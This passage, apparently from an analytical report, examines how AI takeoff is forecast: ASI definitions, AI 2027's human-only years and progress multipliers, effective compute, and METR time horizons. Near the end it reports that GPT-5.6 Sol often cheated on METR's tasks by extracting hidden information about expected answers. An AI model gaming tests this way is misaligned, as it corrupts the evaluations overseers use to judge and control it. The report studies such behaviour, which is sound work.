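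Some forecasts don't stop at a particular level of ability. The AI Futures Project's model tracks ASI as a milestone but continues beyond it, with progress levelling off as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe one theoretical limit, universal AI, which by definition achieves the highest possible average score across all tasks that a computer could simulate. No computer can run universal AI, so developers can only approximate it. A forecast that runs "until the limits" therefore has no definite end date, and readers who want a duration from it have to choose how close to the limit counts as the end.

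### World output as an end point

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff uses world output, so it does not require measuring ability. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. He adds that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, so the early stages of a slow takeoff would be very noticeable.

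The test depends on how growth accelerates, which Davidson describes with the ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast, so the step from eight years to two is fast. Yet the same path passes Christiano's four-year test for a slow takeoff, because the last four years before the one-year doubling begins include the whole two-year doubling. Two forecasters could therefore agree on this path for the economy but disagree about whether takeoff was fast.

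Davidson uses economic output because it tends to rise with military power, technological progress and a civilisation's total productive capacity. He also points out that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities exist, and notes that Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar criticism of output measures. For example, a company with a SIAR could use it only for its own research, so world output would hardly change during the period when safety researchers most needed to know what the company had built.

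Output can also stay low after companies adopt AI throughout the economy. In Davidson's growth model, if machinery, buildings and technology stay fixed, even an infinite supply of cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold. Going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion could therefore fall far short of doubling output. The test measures how much AI has changed the economy, but it could fail to distinguish a TED-AI from an ASI if the economy is short of factories.

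### Uneven ability

Nearly every definition of ASI contains a phrase such as "virtually all cognitive tasks", and present systems show why that phrase matters. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. According to the article, Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

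In the same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026).

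Ease of checking doesn't explain all of the unevenness. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's figures for its own agents, which completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Programmers can usually test such code automatically, so these tasks should have been among the easier ones to check.

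An AI could surpass every living mathematician but be unable to write an acceptable paper on an open-ended question or design a useful test. It wouldn't be a SIAR, because that milestone covers AI research, which includes choosing directions and designing tests. It would also fail the April 2025 definition of ASI, which covers every cognitive task, so a single weak one disqualifies a system. Few systems would ever pass if forecasters applied "every" literally.

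The December 2025 definition allows for some weakness, since 5% of remote jobs can remain beyond the AI. But a job contains many tasks, and an AI that fails at one of them hasn't fully automated the job. Suppose each job consists of 20 tasks and the AI can do 95% of all tasks, with failures scattered at random. It can then fully automate only about 36% of jobs. To automate 95% of jobs, it would need to do about 99.7% of tasks. In reality the failures would cluster, and the AI could automate more jobs if they fell mostly in a few specialised occupations. But many jobs involve open-ended judgment, so a weakness there could leave far more than 5% of jobs beyond the AI.

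The AI also does not meet Bostrom's definition or Yudkowsky and Soares's, unless open-ended work is a small enough exception to fit within "virtually all" or "almost every". Genewein and colleagues exclude systems that are superhuman in only one domain, such as Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians had not managed to do. On that single task, their result is close to the level that Genewein and colleagues have in mind, but the definition of ASI requires that level across virtually all tasks, from a system working without Alpöge.

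The *Takeoff speeds report* uses a weighted average, in which each task's weight is the total amount people earned by doing it in 2020. Few people earn a living from pure mathematics, so even perfect ability at it would barely increase the percentage of tasks AI can do. Different weights could give an AI that excels at mathematics a much higher score. Under Christiano's test, mathematical ability counts only if it raises output, and weaknesses don't count against the AI, so an uneven AI could pass by transforming a few large industries.

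If a definition requires ability at nearly every task, the date depends on the areas where AI improves most slowly. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast assumes those areas catch up quickly, allowing only half a SAR-to-SIAR step for ability to spread from AI research to everything else. They reason that an AI extremely good at research would easily acquire many other skills. The gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe is some evidence against this, but it concerns systems far below a SIAR. AI research involves so much open-ended work that an AI would have to overcome much of its weakness at such work to become a SIAR. It is less clear how quickly an AI would acquire skills that AI research doesn't exercise, and a developer could release several systems between the first SIAR and an ASI while working on those skills.

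## Calendar time and human-only years

Kokotajlo and Lifland divided AI 2027's takeoff into three stages: from superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR), from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and from SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI). For each stage, they estimated how long the research would take humans alone and how much AI would speed it up. They then used a simulation to combine these estimates into calendar time, expressed in months.

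### Human-only years

A human-only year is the software progress that human researchers would make in one year without AI help and with fixed hardware. For the first stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a company that has built an SC but isn't allowed to use it for research. The company keeps the same number of researchers and the same chips, and it can't train anything with more compute than it took to train the SC. The time the researchers would need to build a SAR is the length of the stage in human-only years. The unit measures an amount of work, so a stage of 95 human-only years could take only weeks of calendar time.

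Their median for the first stage is four years, which they reached by estimating how long it would take to supply each thing the first SC might lack. They gave a 15% chance that it is already a SAR, in which case the stage takes no time. Building the missing training environments would take people about two years, or about five if those environments also need much more compute. Closing a gap that needs new science would also take about five years. They expect years rather than decades because game-playing AI overcame similar barriers in the decade or so after AlphaGo.

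The 19-year figure for the second stage comes from a calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that people have done the equivalent of ten years of research by the time AI can replace the company's median researcher. Reaching a SAR takes about five more years, which multiplies the total by 1.5. A SIAR's lead over the best researcher is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times, from 15 years to 33.75. The difference is 18.75 years, which rounds to 19.

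This result is very sensitive to the five-year figure for the first step. If that step took ten years, the second stage would take 60. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the step is 1 to 25 years. The same calculation with those endpoints gives about 2.3 and 390 years, close to their published interval of 2.3 to 380.

The forecast measures the third stage in multiples of the second, with a median of 1.5, or about 80 more years using the central figures. The simulation, which also varies the other inputs, gives a median of 95 years and an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million.

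### The progress multiplier

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. If a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would have made in five weeks without, the multiplier is 5. The same team calls it uplift in later work.

A speed-up multiplier always compares AI progress with what people would achieve without AI at the same point in AI's development, when they may have used up many of the easier ideas. A multiplier of 2,000 therefore doesn't mean that AI improves 2,000 times faster than it does now. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, an essay on AI 2027, makes this point about the scenario's top speed-up of about 2,500 times.

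A forecaster can divide human-only years by the multiplier to get calendar time. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that this works because both numbers refer to the same stage of research. His team had got this wrong in its separate 2025 model of when the SC would arrive, which assumed that AI that doubled researchers' speed would permanently double the rate of progress, even as ideas became harder to find.

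The definition also needs a fixed human workforce for comparison. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by laying off researchers it no longer needed, even if its AI didn't change. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore use the staff and compute that AI 2027's fictional leading company would have had if earlier trends had continued.

### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the SC's multiplier by listing ways in which almost unlimited coding labour could save experimental compute. A company could give all its chips to one team at a time, which they thought would speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times. Running smaller experiments and catching bugs before they ruin a run might each multiply the speed by another 1.2 to 2, and more informative experiments might multiply it by 1.1 to 1.5. Shared blind spots among copies of the same AI might reduce the gain. The combined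 estimate was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

The same method gave 417 for a SAR. They rejected that estimate because it felt too high, and relied instead on two other methods, both based on small surveys.

One method starts from how much researchers depend on compute. If everyone at a company worked 30 times faster, each person would have a thirtieth of the compute for every hour of their own time. In an informal Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median researcher expected ten times the compute to speed up their work by 1.2 to 2 times. Six AI safety researchers on Slack estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of the compute, and their median answer was 60% of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because researchers at leading companies probably need more compute than the people who answered.

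They extrapolated the 40% figure to a thirtieth of the compute and got 22%, so researchers working 30 times faster would make progress about 7 times faster. Their formula actually gives 26%, or nearly 8 times. The other factors in their breakdown bring the total speedup to 26 times. The factor of 3 for extra copies was a guess, and the factor of 2.5 for better researchers is the square root of the median answer in their survey of eight friends.

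The other method uses interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined having 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast, and estimated that this would speed up overall progress by 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this mean because their multiplier covers only software, and about half of overall progress comes from compute. They then applied the same factor of 2.5, which gave 24.

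They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, and chose 25. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods use the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people and both have a 90% interval that spans more than a factor of 15. The five interviewees also estimated each source of speed-up separately, and the product of these estimates was about 14, nearly three times their direct answers.

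The last two multipliers are extrapolations beyond human ability. A SIAR is two median-to-best steps above a SAR, and Kokotajlo and Lifland valued each step at 3.25, the eight friends' figure for choosing better experiments. They multiplied the SAR multiplier of 25 by roughly 10 to get 250. For ASI, they reduced a naive factor of about 18 to 8, then multiplied 250 by 8 to get 2,000.

### From years of work to months

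The multiplier is 5 at the start of the first stage, so four human-only years of work would take 0.8 calendar years at that rate. It is 25 at the end, when the same work would take 0.16 calendar years. The stage's actual length must be between these two figures and depends on how the multiplier rises.

Kokotajlo and Lifland raise it exponentially, so that equal steps multiply it by equal factors. Let *H* be the human-only years in a stage and *x* the fraction of the work already done. If the multiplier goes from *a* to *b*, its value at *x* is *a*(*b*/*a*)ˣ. A small slice of the work, *H* d*x*, takes that many years divided by the multiplier at the time. Adding up the slices from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1 gives the calendar time:

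*T* = *H*(1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

For the first stage, this is 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / ln 5, or about 0.40 years.

| Stage | Human-only years (median) | Multiplier | Time by the formula | Simulated median | Gap between median dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years | 4 months |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years | 4 months |
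| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years | 5 months |

The formula reproduces the published medians well. Most of the difference in the first row comes from the 15% chance that the stage takes no time. Including that chance lowers the median amount of work from 4 human-only years to about 3.4, and the calendar time to about 0.34 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the multiplier as rising "over time", which could also mean that it rises exponentially with calendar time rather than with work done. That interpretation gives 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11 years, a much worse match for the second and third stages.

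Kokotajlo and Lifland give the second stage an 80% interval of 0.04 to 56 years, but the 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6. Applying the formula to their human-only interval gives 0.04 to 5.9 years, and their 80% interval for the date of the SIAR ends in 2034.

Progress is slowest at the start of a stage, so the first half of the work in the first stage takes more than two-thirds of the time. Doubling the final multiplier to 50 would shorten this stage from 0.40 to 0.31 years, while doubling the starting multiplier to 10 would shorten it to 0.26 years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the multiplier of 5 for the SC.

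The simulation varies the amount of work but treats the multipliers as known, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation. Their 90% interval for the SAR's multiplier in the first survey method is 8 to 139, and they calculated the later multipliers from the SAR's. If the later multipliers scaled in proportion, the three central times would add up to about two years with a true SAR multiplier of 8 and about four months with one of 139.

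Professional forecasters from FutureSearch also estimated the first two stages. Their aggregate for SC to SAR was 0.55 years. For SAR to SIAR, three of them gave a median of 11.5 human-only years, which is less work than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. But their median calendar time was one year, more than three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. Together, these medians imply an average speed-up of about 12 times, less than half of what Kokotajlo and Lifland assume at the start of that stage. Three people's medians need not fit together exactly, but the disagreement seems to be mainly about the speed-up.

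### Why the medians do not add

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast assumes a median date of March 2027 for the SC and gives median dates of July 2027 for the SAR, November 2027 for the SIAR and April 2028 for ASI. The median dates for the SIAR and ASI are five months apart, but the median time from SIAR to ASI is 0.16 years, or about two months. Both figures are correct and come from the same simulation.

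A simpler case shows how this happens. Suppose a takeoff has two stages, and each is equally likely to last one, two or six months, regardless of how long the other lasts. The median for each stage is two months. The nine equally likely combinations total 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 months, so the median total is seven months. The median end dates of the two stages are therefore month two and month seven, which are five months apart, even though the median length of the second stage is two months.

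The total is higher than four because a stage can run over by much more than it can finish early, and either of the two stages can run over. In five of the nine combinations, at least one stage takes six months. The size of the effect depends on how closely the stages are linked. If a slow first stage always meant an equally slow second one, the medians would add up exactly. Kokotajlo and Lifland link their first two stages only partly.

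Adding the three simulated medians gives about nine months, whereas the median date of ASI is thirteen months after the SC. The team's later forecasts have the same problem. On AXRP, Lifland said that his median dates for the Automated Coder (AC) and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) were three years apart, but that his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. Subtracting one date from the other would more than double Lifland's estimate of that part of the takeoff. Readers who want a typical duration need the forecaster's distribution for the duration itself.

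### The long tail

The 80% interval for ASI runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, mostly because of the third stage. If that stage needed 7.5 jumps the size of the second stage, the top of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval, the work would take about 15,000 human-only years, even with everything else at its central value. AI that speeds up research 250 to 2,000 times would finish this in about 25 calendar years. The top of the interval for human-only years is a million, which would take the same AI well over a thousand calendar years.

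Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the million was probably too high, but they could imagine progress slowing dramatically if developers had to reach ASI through software alone. Their forecast excludes additional chips, so a developer that runs out of good software ideas has no other way to make progress.

The tail is hard to see on their chart. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked how ASI could have a 90th percentile after 2100 when the curve seemed to reach zero around 2032. Others explained that the curve shows probability per year. After 2032 that probability is under 1% a year but still above zero, and it adds up to more than 10% over many decades.

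### Letting compute grow

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model drops human-only years. It simulates how coding ability, research taste and compute for experiments combine to improve AI, with the supply of compute growing throughout. Very slow takeoffs become less likely, because a developer with no good software ideas left can still make progress by buying chips. Very fast takeoffs also become less likely, mainly because AI's research taste improves more slowly in the model than the 2025 forecast implied.

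With Lifland's inputs, the median takeoff from SC to ASI is longer than AI 2027's median of about one year, but there is a 38% chance that takeoff is at least that fast. The chance of reaching ASI within a year of the weaker AC milestone is 26%. Most of the difference presumably comes from the extra time between AC and SC.

The model gives a 26% chance of getting from AC to ASI within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design and production and on the wider economy. Those effects take longer to matter than software progress does, so they raise the three-year figure more than the one-year figure. He also thought that companies with huge amounts of AI labour would move into research that needs less compute. His adjustment moves the median from over three years to between one and three. On AXRP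 he gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten.

AI 2027's forecast also assumed that the superhuman coder (SC) would arrive in March 2027, which probably makes its takeoff look faster than it would without that assumption. In the model, 17% of all simulations have a feedback loop at least as strong as AI 2027's, compared with 35% of those in which the SC arrives in 2027. The same inputs that make AI good at research early also make it improve quickly afterwards. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that this link holds in reality, because a later takeoff would start with far more compute.

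Since then, the team has changed its forecast dates more than its forecast takeoff speeds. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The medians for TED-AI also moved about 1.5 years earlier, so the gap between the two milestones hardly changed. Small adjustments to Kokotajlo's inputs made his forecast takeoff slightly faster.

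In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, adding training runs to the model slowed takeoff somewhat, while two of Lifland's revised estimates sped it up. Early results from tests of research taste persuaded him that AI's taste improves about a tenth faster than he had estimated. He also raised his estimate of the best researcher's advantage over the median one from 3.7 to 4 times.

Brendan Halstead, who contributed a forecast for the first time, applied upper and lower limits to the simulated time from AC to TED-AI. He capped a quarter of the simulations at two years, a quarter at five and a quarter at ten to allow for AI speeding up chip production. He also set a minimum of six months for a quarter of the simulations to allow for unforeseen delays. Lifland had corrected only for faster chip production, also by making takeoff faster, so their adjusted forecasts differ partly in what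 they correct for.

Since August, all the team's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. To predict what will actually happen, a reader also has to account for deliberate slowdowns. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a takeoff within one year on this assumption, and a reader thinks there is a 40% chance of a slowdown that would rule that out. The reader's overall probability is then 60% of 30%, or 18%. Lifland's 30% and 60% predate the team's decision to use this assumption, so it isn't clear how much they already allow for slowdowns.

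### The objection that the inputs are guesses

Much of the criticism of AI 2027's takeoff has concerned its largest multipliers. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* is named after a rule in computing that limits how much a process can gain when only some of its parts speed up. In the comments on the critique, its author gave an example in which AI is vastly better than people at most research activities but no faster at a few that make up 1% of the work. Progress could then be at most 100 times faster, well short of AI 2027's multipliers of 250 and 2,000.

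Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a version of this argument and replied that AI can also choose better work. Even when researchers spend half their time running experiments and AI doesn't speed that half up at all, progress can more than double if AI chooses much better experiments.

Ryan Greenblatt replied instead that each milestone describes the AI's weakest relevant skill. A SAR has to beat people at every activity that would otherwise hold research back, so no slow 1% of the work remains. The critic accepted this in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew the objection as originally stated, but was now inclined to expect more human-only years before each milestone, because milestones that require so much are harder to reach. Calendar time depends on the ratio of human-only years to the AI speedup, so adding human-only years can slow the takeoff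 as much as reducing the speedup would.

The critic still found the highest speed-ups hard to believe. A commenter suggested imagining a company with only 300 researchers, all of ordinary ability and thinking 100 times more slowly than normal. The commenter argued that it would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI on the same compute, so a workforce that is better, faster and larger should make much quicker progress. The critic replied that building AI may involve activities other than thinking, coding and analysing data, and that nobody had published a full list of them. The comparison supports a large speed-up but doesn't show whether it would be 200-fold or 2,000-fold.

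Human-only years have even less evidence behind them than the multipliers. No survey covers them, and Lifland called them the method's biggest weakness on AXRP because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Kokotajlo based some of the estimates on his own ideas, and Lifland extrapolated roughly from those to the later stages. In December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. They argued that this was unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to forecast takeoff by extrapolation alone.

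The AI Futures Project likewise describes many of the inputs to its newer model as "intuitive guesses". It argues that a forecaster without a model still makes such guesses but doesn't state them. A model lets readers see which guesses matter and replace the ones they disagree with. The project also thinks that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. That argument applies more to the date of AC, for which there are trends to extrapolate, than to what follows it. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusts the model less on takeoff speeds than on dates.

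One practical advantage of the newer model is that researchers can measure some of its inputs. Lifland changed two of them in August because of a test of research taste. For a comparable test of the 19 or 95 human-only years, a company would have to build a SAR or a SIAR and then continue its research without it for decades.

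## Effective compute and capability indices

Some forecasters measure takeoff in effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the algorithms' efficiency relative to a fixed reference. They use it because a developer can count the arithmetic operations in a training run, whereas nobody can observe 19 human-only years of research. In Davidson's illustration for Open Philanthropy, one operation with 2025 software may achieve as much as ten with 2020 software.

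### Measuring efficiency

Suppose an old training method needs 10²⁴ operations to reach a certain test score, and a new method needs 10²³. The new method is ten times as efficient, and researchers call this factor of ten a compute-equivalent gain. If a developer uses the new method with 10²⁴ operations, the effective compute is 10²⁵ operations, because the old method would supposedly have needed that many to do equally well.

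Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a real example in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). OpenAI used about the same amount of training compute for GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b in 2025, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The scores of other GPT models show roughly how much compute the older methods would have needed to match its score. The comparison implies that efficiency multiplied by 2 to 5 each year, or by about 30 to 3,000 over five years.

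A model's effective compute depends on which ability the forecaster chooses to measure. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate that efficiency grew threefold a year, measured by how well models predict the next piece of text. Its guess is 4.5-fold for tasks people want done, such as programming without supervision, and it notes much larger gains in competition programming. Two forecasters who both write "four orders of magnitude" may therefore mean different amounts of improvement.

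Researchers usually estimate efficiency growth from released models. They can pick a score and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time, or fit a statistical model to compute, scores and release dates. Both methods have too little data. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, which compounds to a gain of about 244 million times in a year.

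Several well-known estimates nevertheless agree closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, an efficiency gain of about 3 to 4 times a year. Ho's own guess is higher, at 10 times a year with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, because it includes the training done after a model has learned to predict text. One criticism of Ho's earlier work was that it ignored differences in the quality of companies' algorithms, which could overstate the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

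### Gaps measured in orders of magnitude

Davidson's central estimates put two orders of magnitude of effective compute between AI that can automate 1% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate 20%, and four more between 20% and 100%. He based them on weak evidence, including how AI's abilities change with model size and how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. If today's AI can't yet do 20% of tasks, the gap from 20% to 100% must also be smaller than the distance from today's AI to AGI. Applying this limit in Open Philanthropy's simulations lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to about 3.3.

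To turn a gap into time, a forecaster divides it by the orders of magnitude gained each year:

years = orders of magnitude / log₁₀(annual growth factor)

If effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, close to the rate in the original online version of Davidson's model, it gains about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and takes about 15 years to grow by six orders of magnitude. If it grows by a factor of 10 each year, the same growth takes six years.

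| Annual growth in effective compute | 1% to 20% of tasks | 20% to 100% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 5.0 years | 10.1 years | 15.1 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 4.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 12 times | 1.9 years | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 50 times | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 3.5 years |

The figure of 12 times comes from multiplying two trends Epoch AI reported around the start of 2025, roughly fourfold growth in training compute and threefold growth in efficiency. Redwood Research reached 16 by multiplying 3.5 by 4.5. The inputs to Kwa's model for METR imply 13.

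No single source gives an up-to-date growth rate for effective compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year but lists no figure for software efficiency. Multiplying that by Ho's guess of a tenfold yearly efficiency gain gives 50 times a year. Ho's interval gives a range of 10 to 250 times a year. At those rates, the six orders of magnitude would take between 2.5 and 6 years.

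These calculations assume constant growth, but growth will change during a takeoff. Open Philanthropy's simplest calculation assumes growth of half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully, still without help from AI, lengthens the estimate for the same gap to about 12 years. Adding the speed-up from AI shortens it to about five.

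METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it was a year earlier. If effective compute growth sped up by the same factor, it would gain twice as many orders of magnitude each year, which squares the annual growth factor. Growth of 13 times a year would become 169 times, and six orders of magnitude would take 2.7 years.

A forecaster also has to measure the gap and the growth rate with the same test. Suppose AI becomes more efficient at programming much faster than at other work. Someone who takes the growth rate from programming and the gap from all cognitive tasks will predict too short a takeoff.

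### Gains that depend on scale

The tenfold gain in the first example might be larger or smaller in a bigger training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the size of the run matters a great deal. They trained small language models using the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current ones, and the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder level.

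They extrapolated to the size of 2023's training runs and estimated that moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer increased compute efficiency 352-fold. The Transformer's advantage would have kept growing after its invention in 2017 simply because developers used it in bigger runs. A better way of dividing compute between larger models and more data increased efficiency by a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the estimated 3,360-fold gain since the LSTM, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other improvements they tested helped by less than a factor of two each, and their combined effect was smaller than the separate results would suggest.

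Whether a series of models shows any growth in efficiency can depend on the reference model. For example, mixture-of-experts is a technique that activates only part of a model at a time. In a series of ever larger Transformers that use it, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the technique doubles the efficiency of an ordinary Transformer at any size, so the growth rate relative to ordinary Transformers is zero.

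This is a serious problem for forecasts of a software-only takeoff, which hold compute fixed. If efficiency grew in the past largely because training runs grew, the historical rate is too high for a period when training runs stay the same size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the effect from an earlier version of the study, which put the total efficiency gain at about 21,400-fold, or a doubling every 7 months. With training runs held at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and most of that gain would still have come from the Transformer. The revised study found a smaller total gain, which probably makes the difference smaller.

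Ho accepts that scale matters but thinks it can't be the whole explanation. Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, and those with LSTMs used fewer than 10¹⁷, so a claim about runs of 10²³ operations is an extrapolation over at least five orders of magnitude. They also didn't test better data or later stages of training. AI improved in the year before Ho wrote even though training compute didn't grow much, and better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does.

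Forethought adds that dependence on scale could make a future takeoff faster. If larger runs make new kinds of improvement possible, a takeoff that starts with far more compute than is available today might bring gains that are currently out of reach. Forethought also cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts keeps growing with scale, reaching 7 times in one and 20 times in the other. If those studies are right, the zero-growth example is wrong in its details, but the rate would still depend on the reference.

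A related question is whether researchers need large runs to discover improvements. In a 2025 article published by Epoch AI, a University of Chicago team concluded from past cases and small tests that the most important advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. But researchers first developed both the Transformer and mixture-of-experts with about 10¹⁹ operations or fewer, roughly a ten-millionth of a leading training run in 2025. A method that works best at large scale can still show enough promise in a small experiment for researchers to discover it, especially if they test it at several sizes and extrapolate.

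The objection matters less for forecasts in which compute keeps growing as before, such as those in the table above. The historical growth rate already includes whatever larger runs contributed, so a forecaster can extrapolate it without knowing how much of it came from scale.

### New paradigms, reinforcement learning and inference

A new kind of AI might have abilities that the old methods could not reach with any amount of compute. Its effective compute on the old scale would then be infinite. A forecaster could use the new method as the reference, but this can make a huge advance look small. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds as much ability with the new method as ten such increases do with the old methods. Two orders of magnitude on the new scale would then equal twenty on the old one.

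Open Philanthropy's framework avoids this by assuming that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods. This assumption still allows for some large changes in approach, because their effects can be matched by a finite increase in compute. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were a major change in 2024. Ho and a co-author estimated that they improved results on certain science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would.

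Reasoning models cause another difficulty because their performance depends on how much compute they use to answer. The same model can be mediocre when it answers immediately and excellent when it has an hour, so training compute alone can't determine its ability. Developers also train these models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, and this requires a supply of suitable tasks. Redwood Research points out that a company can keep buying tasks and data without making its compute more productive, so this spending doesn't fit the formula as either compute or algorithms.

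Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, also distorts the measurement. DistilBERT kept 97% of the original BERT model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Researchers who count only the small model's compute see a more than thirtyfold efficiency gain, even though training the small model required training the large one first. The gain also doesn't necessarily help a developer build anything more capable than the original.

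Physical compute is becoming a poor guide to which model is better. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Effective compute accounts for such cases by counting a better model trained with less compute as more efficient. But "efficiency" then includes every cause of improvement except compute, and a measure of ability would give most of the same information more directly. The AI Futures Project now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default on its website, partly because it finds the idea that a single amount of training compute determines ability "increasingly fraught".

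### Time horizon

The best-known measure of ability in takeoff forecasts is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. If the curve crosses 50% at two hours, the AI's 50% time horizon is two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks by how long they take people, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster.

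Success is less regular than the curve suggests. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it completed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

METR (2026) estimates that the time horizon of models released since 2023 has doubled about every 131 days. That estimate uses the set of tasks as revised in January 2026, and the older set gave 165 days. A trend this regular would be useful to forecasters if they knew which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers.

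The effective compute needed to double an AI's time horizon may not be constant. A two-year project may require few skills that a one-year project doesn't, so an AI that learns to plan and correct its mistakes well enough might handle projects of any length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, even though its ability was finite. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only ten times as many orders of magnitude as the first, or twenty times as many if the saving is 5%. Forecasts can therefore be very sensitive to the assumed saving. According to Kwa's note for METR, changing this assumption can move the AI Futures Project's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

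The time horizon is also getting harder to measure, because the best models can now do most of METR's tasks. METR warns that its results above 16 hours are unreliable. Understanding AI, a newsletter, noted that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and few were left that could establish an upper limit. With fewer informative tasks, the estimates also depend more on how the results are analyzed. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

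In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. At one doubling every 131 days, the difference between the lowest and highest figures equals more than a year and a half of progress.

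### The Epoch Capabilities Index

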